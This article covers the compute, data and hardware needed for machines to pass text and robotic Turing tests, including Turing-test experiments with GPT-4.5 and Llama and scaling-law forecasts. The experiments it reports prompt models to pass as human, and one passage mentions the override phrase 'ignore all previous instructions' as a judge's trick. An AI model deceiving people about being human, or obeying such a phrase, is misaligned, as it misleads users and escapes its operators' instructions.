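# Hardware and compute limits on building Turing-Test-level systems: language models and robots

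## The text test, the robot test and the units of computing

A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The original version, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), covers only typed conversation. Later writers extended the test to physical action, so that a machine would also have to see, move and handle things as people do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have passed short conversational tests since 2025, but robots lag well behind, partly because of the resources they need. A conversational system needs text to learn from and computers to run on. A robot also needs hands, sensors, motors, batteries and records of physical movement, and the internet has far fewer such records than it has text. The amount of computing, money, data and electricity that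 a Turing-test-level machine would need therefore depends on which test it has to pass.

### Turing's game and his hardware forecast

The text test is a typed conversation under the rules of Turing's original test, which he introduced as a party game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' voices and looks. The interrogator may raise any subject, from sonnets to chess problems, but cannot demand a practical demonstration, so a player can claim to be strong without having to prove it.

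Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10⁹ (one billion) binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That is 125 megabytes of storage. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, so he was predicting roughly a 6,000-fold increase.

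Turing based the figure on a guess about the brain, whose storage capacity was estimated at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of this capacity and that visual memories took up most of the rest, which is why he added that 10⁹ should do "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. Speed did not worry him, because the electronic parts that he treated as counterparts of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. His argument about speed was weaker than the one about storage, because it compares one component with one cell, and a brain has around a hundred billion cells working at the same time.

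Turing thought the hard part was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. Sixty workers at that rate, with no days off, produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough to fill the store. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. He also warned that nobody would find a good child-machine at the first attempt. Experimenters would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another, a process he compared to evolution. Language models follow the same outline, with programmers writing a fairly short learning program and the training text supplying nearly everything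 else.

### From pen-pal to robot

In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a five-minute game is far too short a test. He reads Turing's paper as a plan for a science of the mind, in which researchers build a machine that can do everything people can do and learn from it how people do it. Harnad ranks the possible tests by level. The lowest level consists of toy models, which reproduce some fragment of human ability, such as chess. T2 is the text test without a time limit. The machine must correspond as a human pen-pal would, with many different people, for a lifetime if need be. T3 requires a robot that can also recognise, sort and handle the things its words refer to, again without anyone being able to tell it from a person. T4 also requires the machine's insides to work like a human nervous system, which Harnad considers more than the science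 needs.

Harnad argues for moving from T2 to T3 because people do more than exchange messages. In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) asked whether a pen-pal machine could go outside and report whether the moon was visible, or dig up truffles and then explain how it had found them. He also imagined correspondents including family photographs with their letters. Photographs are now a much weaker test because many current language models accept pictures, but a machine still needs a body to dig up truffles. Harnad also suspected that only a machine with T3 abilities could keep passing T2 for a lifetime, because talk about the physical world draws on experience of it. He acknowledged that this hypothesis might be false, and it is still disputed whether builders can develop language and physical skill separately.

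T3 requires only abilities that nearly everyone has, such as finding their way around a kitchen. A robot need not beat a chess champion to pass, since most people cannot. A robot that passed would come close to a full cognitive model, a single system with the whole range of human verbal, perceptual, motor and learning abilities, whatever its internal design.

Two more recent proposals also require a body but change nearly everything else about the test. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an "embodied Turing test" that begins with animals. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to leap through trees, and each would pass if its behaviour matched that of the living animal. The group, most of them neuroscientists, wanted to work upwards through worms, flies, fish,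 rodents and primates. They argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought in very little time, so most of the work towards human-level intelligence lies in matching animals. AI reached fluent conversation before it matched animals, which is evidence that language doesn't require animal skills first, but their claim about where most of the work lies could still be right.

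Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip maker NVIDIA, presented a household example of the robot test in a talk released as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025). Radical Ventures' *Jim Fan on The Future of Robotics and Embodied AI*, an account of a later session, gives the details. A party leaves a house messy. The owner goes to work and returns to a clean house and a cooked dinner, with no clear sign of whether a person or a robot did the work. Fan's shortest definition, quoted from a conference talk in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026), is that "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task."

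| Test | Duration | Judge | Task | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Five minutes in his forecast | An average interrogator | Typed conversation | None |
| Harnad's T2 | A lifetime | Anyone who writes to it | Typed conversation | None in the test itself |
| Harnad's T3 | A lifetime | Anyone who meets it | Everything people ordinarily do in word and action | A real robot |
| Embodied Turing test of Zador and colleagues | From single tasks to lifelong memory | Comparison with recordings of the living animal | Skills of one species, such as building a dam | A robot or a simulation |
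| Fan's physical Turing test | About a working day | A householder who sees only the result | Cleaning a house and cooking dinner | A real robot |

Each of these differences changes how much computing a program needs. A longer test requires it to remember more. Five minutes of typing comes to a few hundred words, which a program can hold in full while it composes each reply. Someone who writes one 500-word letter a week for fifty years produces 1.3 million words, and a program acting as their lifelong pen-pal must remember what matters in them. It must also keep up with the news, so its makers have to keep teaching it.

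The choice of judge matters because errors accumulate. A system that gives itself away in one conversation out of a hundred has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred independent conversations without a slip. Its chance of meeting Harnad's standard, "anyone and everyone, for a lifetime", is practically zero. Fan's householder is much more lenient. A robot that worked slowly, on wheels, and took four tries to pick up each glass could still pass if it broke nothing and finished by evening. In the embodied test of Zador and colleagues, the same clumsiness would be immediately obvious from a comparison with recordings of the real animal.

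Housework covers a wide range of tasks by the standards of robotics but a narrow one by Harnad's. A robot could satisfy Fan's householder without being able to hold a conversation, and it would still count as a partial model on Harnad's ladder, alongside the chess programs. The tests also differ over simulation. Zador and colleagues accept a virtual animal in a virtual world, which removes the need for robot hardware but requires computing the physics. Harnad allows simulation for design and rehearsal but not for the test, because he argues that a simulated robot does not act in the world, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly. A virtual beaver that passed Zador and colleagues' test would therefore be ineligible for Harnad's.

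### The units

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. To total a bill for ten kinds of item, a shopper multiplies each price by a quantity and adds up the results, which takes ten multiplications and nine additions, or 19 FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. The two units are often confused because they are spelled so similarly, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. A shopper who takes five seconds over each operation works at 0.2 FLOP/s.

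A neural network does the same kind of sum on a vast scale. It multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers, called parameters, then adds up the products and passes the totals to the next layer. The parameters are like the prices on the bill. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and on average somewhat shorter than a word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and a correction procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the trained model to produce text or, in a robot, actions.

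In the simplest designs, the model uses every parameter for each token, in one multiplication and one addition. A small language model with one billion parameters therefore needs about 2 billion FLOP per token, and about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a reply of 150 words, or some 200 tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because correcting the parameters after each prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Training on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as 300 million replies. A data-centre chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need two weeks for the training and four thousandths of a second for the arithmetic of one reply, although in practice fetching the parameters from memory also takes time. At the common 16 binary digits per parameter, the model takes up sixteen times the storage that Turing thought sufficient.

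### Running, training and finding out how

"How much computing would it take?" can mean three things. Running a system requires a certain speed and amount of memory for as long as it is in use. Training it requires a certain total amount of computation, which its makers can spread over many chips or many months. Finding out how to build it requires computing for all the earlier experiments, including the failures. Someone who downloads a finished model needs only enough computing to run it. A company that follows a published method also needs enough to train the model, and whoever builds the first such system needs enough for the experiments as well.

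Comparisons with the brain often mix up running and training. Zador and colleagues compare the energy needed to train the language model GPT-3, more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, with the 20 watts on which a human brain works. The first figure is a total and the second is a rate, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time. Over twenty years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training GPT-3 took nearly 300 times as much energy as a brain uses between birth and the age of twenty. The brain's total leaves out the energy used during evolution, which shaped the many skills that, as the same article stresses, animals have at birth or acquire quickly. Comparing the energy used in operation would instead require the power that the model's computers draw while it answers.

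The computing used to search for a design is the easiest of the three to overlook. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers assumed that no work would be wasted, so it left out the search, but his plan to build and teach one child-machine after another requires it. Training compute usually means the computing used to set one model's parameters, so it excludes every model that the developers abandoned. If a laboratory tries thirty versions of a design, each with a tenth of the computing of the final run, the trials use three times as much computing as the final run. Zador and colleagues expected the search to be one of the greatest technical obstacles for embodied systems. Training one large network on a single task, such as controlling a body in three-dimensional space, could already take days on specialised hardware, and their plan called for many groups to improve many artificial animals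 over many generations. They asked for a computing facility that researchers would share, as they share particle accelerators and large telescopes.

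## The language models that passed, and the compute that trained them

Three language models have passed a short text test under controlled conditions: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. Meta published the size of its model and the amount of text used to train it, from which the training compute can be calculated as about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is some 300,000 times the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published these details for its models, and estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from about 6 × 10²⁵ to nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The test results do not closely follow these figures, because a set of written instructions changed the scores at least as much as the choice of model did.

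### The three-party experiments

The evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a study by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026). They released their first results in 2025 and published the full study in *PNAS* in May 2026. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which one was human, state a level of confidence and give a reason. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the program's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away.

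Jones and Bergen ran this experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment and assigned roles and programs at random. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games.

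The programs were GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was included to check the judges, because a language model's high score would mean little if they could not tell even ELIZA from a person.

Before the conversation started, each language model also received written instructions, called a prompt. In the minimal prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona and the two strongest models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They tested GPT-4o only with the minimal prompt.

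The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50 per cent.

| Program | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
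| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed easily, since both groups chose it over the real person well over half the time. Llama's pass is less secure because it won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 55 per cent. With the minimal prompt, both models' win rates were significantly below 50 per cent among the undergraduates, but not among the Prolific volunteers.

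Jones and Bergen explain that a program can seem more human than people do because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a program can fit that idea better than a particular stranger does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Expectations of machines even helped ELIZA, which some interrogators judged human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

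Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. That is a lower bar, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was never his criterion for passing. Interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 44 per cent against Llama. With the minimal prompt, they were right in 64 and 62 per cent of games across both groups, which still met the forecast, although the undergraduates alone were right more than 70 per cent of the time.

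In most earlier tests, which had two parties, the judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that after five minutes judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for actual people and 22 per cent for ELIZA. *Who are you?* describes a much larger online game in which more than 1.5 million players held two-minute chats and identified a bot correctly 60 per cent of the time. Two-party tests inflate a machine's score when judges are inclined to believe that anyone might be human. GPT-4's 54 per cent therefore falls short of the human score, even though 50 per cent in a three-party game would mean that judges picked the program as the human as often as they picked the person.

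### Counting the operations in training

For a language model of Llama's design, the rule of roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a training compute of

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from three small calculations that training performs for every parameter at every token.

Suppose a parameter with the value 0.5 connects an input of 4 to one of the layer's outputs. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by the input (0.5 × 4 = 2) and adds the product to the output's total. That takes two operations. The computer then compares the prediction with the token that came next, and in the backward pass it works back through the layers to find what caused the error. If the error rises by 0.1 for each unit of increase in this output, the computer multiplies 0.1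 by the parameter (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) and adds the result to a total for the input, so that the previous layer can be corrected too. It also multiplies 0.1 by the input (4 × 0.1 = 0.4) and adds the result to a running total that determines how far to adjust the parameter. The backward pass therefore takes four operations, and the two passes together take six.

Adjusting the parameters also takes arithmetic, but only once per batch of text. Llama's batches held 16 million tokens, so the added arithmetic per token is negligible.

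The rule's one substantial omission is attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the tokens before it. The comparisons take more computation as the text gets longer. Llama has 126 layers, each of which represents a token by 16,384 numbers. These dimensions imply that attention adds about 4 per cent to the total when the model processes text in stretches of 8,000 tokens, as it did in the main stage of training. In a later stage, which extended the stretches to about 131,000 tokens, it adds about two-thirds. For models known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, N should include only the parameters that a token uses. Llama uses all of its parameters for every token.

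### Llama's training run

Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the total that Meta reports. At 16 binary digits per parameter, the finished model takes up about 6,500 times the storage that Turing thought a computer would need for his game.

The hardware provides a check on the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, each of which sustained about 400 trillion FLOP/s, roughly two-fifths of its maximum. Together they performed 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and at that speed the training takes 67 days, or about 26 million chip-hours. The training data ran to the end of 2023 and the paper appeared on 23 July 2024. If the run began no earlier than the data ended, it had to fit into about 200 days, which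 rules out a run more than three times as large. The check is loose because Meta's speed figure also depends on counting the model's operations, but it rules out a large mistake.

The real run took longer than the 67 days that perfect operation would have required. Part of it used only 8,192 chips, and breakdowns were common. In its log, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to the memory attached to them.

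The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It omits the experiments beforehand and post-training, in which Meta used examples and human preferences to turn the text predictor into an assistant. To choose the model's size, Meta trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The largest of these trials used 10²² FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the compute for the final run. This kind of search took little compute because Meta already had a working design and only needed to choose its size.

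### Estimates for OpenAI's models

Without published figures for N and D, outsiders have to infer OpenAI's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, does this partly from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on standard AI tests, using models whose training compute is known, and then reads off the compute that would usually produce a given model's scores. On models with known compute, the method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Llama-3.1-405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low.

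Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Llama. The match is a coincidence, since the Llama figure is calculated and the GPT-4o figure is a rough guess. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute conflict. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If those chips ran as efficiently as Meta's, the training run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is slightly above Epoch AI's figure of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run.

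The higher range is more believable. Epoch AI considered the evidence on GPT-4.5's chips and training time better than the evidence on its FLOP. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster of computers had enough compute for the training run. The notes also show that OpenAI charged ten to fifteen times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which suggests a much larger model. An estimate from test scores would also be too low for any model that scored poorly for its size. Based on the hardware evidence, GPT-4.5 took 3 to 15 times as much training compute as Llama.

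### Win rates beside compute

| Program | Training compute (FLOP) | Win rate, persona prompt | Win rate, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores; 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ from hardware | 73% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | None | Not applicable | 23% |

GPT-4.5, which was trained with more compute than Llama, won more often with the persona prompt but had no advantage with the minimal prompt. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, which had no training. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and Llama's by 18 without changing either model's parameters. The larger training run may have made GPT-4.5 better at playing a part, an ability that showed only when the prompt described the part. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human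 Than Real Humans*, Bergen drew a similar distinction between being able to appear human and being able to work out what that would take. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differ in their data, post-training and makers.

GPT-4o's 21 per cent is best compared with Llama's 38 per cent, since both models then had the minimal prompt. Llama scored 56 per cent with a persona, so the gap between that score and GPT-4o's doesn't show that two models with equal compute can differ enormously. In the earlier two-party test, Jones and colleagues did give GPT-4o a persona, and undergraduates judged it human 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real people. GPT-4o might well have passed the three-party test with the same help.

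Llama's result shows that 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training can be enough to pass, given suitable post-training and a good prompt, but it doesn't show that a smaller run would fail. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came close to the human score in the two-party test, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, took only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that participants had more trouble telling its imitations of social media discussions from genuine ones than they had with GPT-4o's. The participants read finished conversations and could not question anyone, so the test was easier for a machine, but it gives no sign that a convincing style requires the largest models.

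There is another reason to think that Llama's training run was larger than the test required. Meta was building a general assistant, and a quarter of the training tokens were mathematics and reasoning, while another 17 per cent were computer code. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent. Some interrogators even judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, and they were right more often than most. The mathematics and code may have improved the model's conversation indirectly, so it would be wrong to subtract 42 per cent from the compute the test required. Still, much of the benefit of extra compute is better knowledge and problem-solving, which a program sometimes does better to conceal in this test.

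### Whether five minutes with untrained judges is enough

Many critics think the short game is too easy. Harnad wanted a lifetime of correspondence, but the median conversation in the five-minute experiments had just eight messages, or about four replies from each witness. The judges were amateurs who got no prize for being right and no feedback to learn from. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, but they rarely did either. A panel that used these methods in every game might do far better, though Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

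Jones and Bergen answer that five minutes is Turing's own figure and has become the usual length, and that it gave their judges enough time to spot ELIZA in most games. They also found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. To test the objection about time, they ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 Prolific volunteers and 396 games, in which conversations lasted fifteen minutes and interrogators could not end them early. The median conversation rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

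GPT-5 also passed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used a smaller training run for GPT-5 and put more of its effort into post-training. GPT-5's lower win rate cannot be attributed to the smaller run, because its test conversations were also three times as long.

The replication answers the complaint that the models passed only because time ran out, but it leaves more doubt about the judges. All the fifteen-minute games used Prolific volunteers, who were already easier to fool than the undergraduates in the five-minute games. Llama's win rate among the volunteers was 65 per cent at five minutes and 56 per cent at fifteen, a drop that could be chance but is in the direction critics would expect. The undergraduates held Llama to 45 per cent at five minutes, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus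 life, and nobody has tested them at fifteen minutes. The 19-point gap between these two groups of amateurs is larger than the 17-point gap between GPT-4.5 and Llama. The finding that knowledge of language models made no difference is weak evidence about experts, because it relies on what ordinary participants said about themselves.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) tested newer models by putting 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which every participant judged the others and was judged by them. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, but with so few participants the experiment can't show how often a skilled judge would tell them apart. Jones and Bergen accept that conversations lasting hours, expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback could each produce a different result.

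## How much training a stricter text test would need

The controlled tests that language models have passed lasted at most fifteen minutes and used amateur judges, so any compute figure for a stricter test must be an extrapolation. The most explicit method, which two Epoch AI researchers proposed in 2023, uses how well a model predicts text to estimate how much of its writing a judge would have to read to recognise a machine. For a test of 10,000 tokens with a judge who makes perfect use of the evidence, the estimate is between 5 × 10³⁹ and 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP, at least a hundred trillion times the training compute of Llama-3.1-405B. With human judges, it falls to between 10²⁶ and 10³⁷ FLOP. A range that wide is of little use as a forecast, and several of the method's premises are doubtful.

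### The Chinchilla formula

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 1.79 nats equals the loss from guessing among six equally likely tokens, since ln 6 ≈ 1.79. No model can reach zero loss on human text, because human writing is not fully predictable.

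Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21 per cent, and doubling the text cuts the data term by 18 per cent.

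Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Because the two exponents are similar, they advised increasing size and data in equal proportion. They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had been trained with the same compute on less text. The formula is named after Chinchilla.

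The published constants were wrong, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied an ideal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. One cause was the rounding of the data exponent, which was really 0.2849. The other was a programming choice that stopped the fitting procedure too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The refitted values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which bring the ideal ratio back to about 20.

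The formula was originally meant for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its advice on this holds up under the various corrections. The direct approach puts the formula to a much more demanding use.

### From loss to a verdict

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, named their method the direct approach because it works from a model's loss, L, and not from comparisons with the brain. If E is the unpredictability of human writing, then L − E measures how far the model's text departs from human text, and that departure is the only evidence a judge has when reading the text.

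Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains the link with a simplified test in which the judge asks no questions and reads a single stream of text, which is equally likely to come from a person or from the model. An ideal judge knows exactly how probable each token would be from either source. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.10 from a person and 0.08 from the model. Its appearance multiplies the odds in favour of a person by 1.25. Other words lower the odds, but if a person is writing, the logarithm of the odds rises by L − E per token on average. The judge stops when the odds reach 10 to 1, so the expected number of tokens is about

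T = ln 10 / (L − E)

Inserting Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, with the constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, gives

- size term: 406.4 / (4.05 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.046
- data term: 410.7 / (1.56 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.083
- excess loss: 0.046 + 0.083 = 0.129 nats per token
- tokens needed: 2.303 / 0.129 ≈ 18

An excess of 0.129 multiplies the odds by about 1.14 per token, or by ten over eighteen tokens. The ideal judge would therefore recognise Llama within a sentence or two. Eighteen is a slight overestimate, because the calculation ignores the one case in eleven in which a run of misleading words leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Including those cases lowers the average number of tokens needed by 18 per cent.

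### Ten thousand tokens

A stricter test might give the judge 10,000 tokens from each witness. That is about 7,500 words, which would take about three hours to type at 40 words a minute. For the ideal judge to need all 10,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to fall to 2.303/10,000, or 0.00023 nats per token. The compute required is the smallest value of 6 × N × D that achieves this loss.

| Constants | Llama's excess loss | Tokens the ideal judge needs for Llama | Compute to make the ideal judge need 10,000 tokens (FLOP) |
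|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.129 | 18 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| The same, before rounding | 0.119 | 19 | 1.2 × 10⁴³ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.075 | 31 | 4.6 × 10³⁹ |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.075 | 31 | 6.5 × 10³⁹ |

The last row uses constants from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to C4, a different collection of web text. All four rows give fairly similar estimates for Llama, but their estimates for 10,000 tokens differ by a factor of almost 6,000. Rounding alone more than doubles the requirement.

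The requirement is large because the loss falls slowly. With the corrected constants, halving the size term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much text. Doubling the number of tokens the judge needs therefore takes about 49 times the compute, and going from 31 tokens to 10,000 takes more than eight doublings.

Small errors in the exponents grow in the same way. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, each exponent has a standard deviation of 0.05 around its original value. Raising both exponents by 0.05 lowers the requirement for 10,000 tokens to about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, and lowering both raises it to almost 10⁵². This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because a fit with different exponents would also have a different A and B. But the data are still far too imprecise to determine the constants well enough. Besiroglu and colleagues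 could read the losses off the graph only to within about 0.01, and the standard error on their floor is 0.03. Both are far larger than the excess of 0.00023 used in the calculation.

Even a 10,000-token test is lenient, because that is the length at which the ideal judge succeeds. Jones and Bergen required judges to do no better than chance. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a definition closer to theirs, in which two sources are indistinguishable over k tokens if a judge who sees that many tokens calls one source human hardly more often than the other. By a standard inequality, the difference between those two rates is at most the square root of half the total excess loss over those tokens. To guarantee that an ideal judge is right no more than 55 per cent of the time, the total can be at most 0.02 nats, compared with 2.3 under the direct approach. Meeting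 the tighter limit over 10,000 tokens would take about 10⁵¹ FLOP with the corrected constants.

### Allowing for human judges

People are far from ideal judges. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes experiments in which people correctly identified the source of a text 58 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with GPT-3. By the formula, an ideal judge would need only 7 to 12 tokens to recognise GPT-3.

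Barnett and Besiroglu represent the gap with a single number, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 draws one-fiftieth as much from each token as the ideal judge and so needs fifty times as many. They show that a judge who notices only one-fiftieth of the evidence, and uses that part perfectly, performs the same on average. Epoch AI polled its own staff for the value. The median was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of about 290, and Epoch AI described the factor as perhaps the most subjective in its model. The effect on a 10,000-token test is enormous:

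| Slowdown factor | Compute, original constants as printed (FLOP) | Compute, corrected constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 4.6 × 10³⁹ |
| 9.85 | 9 × 10³⁶ | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| 53.1 | 2 × 10³² | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 289 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

The lowest figure is about twice Llama's training compute and within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5. If human judges are that slow, current models could already pass a three-hour test. But the same test would need hundreds of millions of times Llama's training compute if judges are only ten times slower than ideal.

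Epoch AI's own published range is for a somewhat different target, the compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its standard was a model that could write scientific papers an expert could not tell from human ones. It therefore let the length of the text vary as well, with an 80 per cent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an outside examination of the method, reran a version of the calculation and obtained a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP with the original constants and 10³⁴ with the corrected ones. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett gave 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as his central estimate and 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper limit. He based these figures on how long a coherent passage Chinchilla could write. If it could write a tweet but not a short blog post,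 he took the slowdown to be at least 10 but less than 50.

Epoch AI also shifted its distribution downwards, because it considers the method's result an upper bound. It multiplied the number of powers of ten above 10²⁵ by five-sevenths, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. That fraction is based on a judgement that the upper bound is probably no more than a few powers of ten too high, not on the scaling data.

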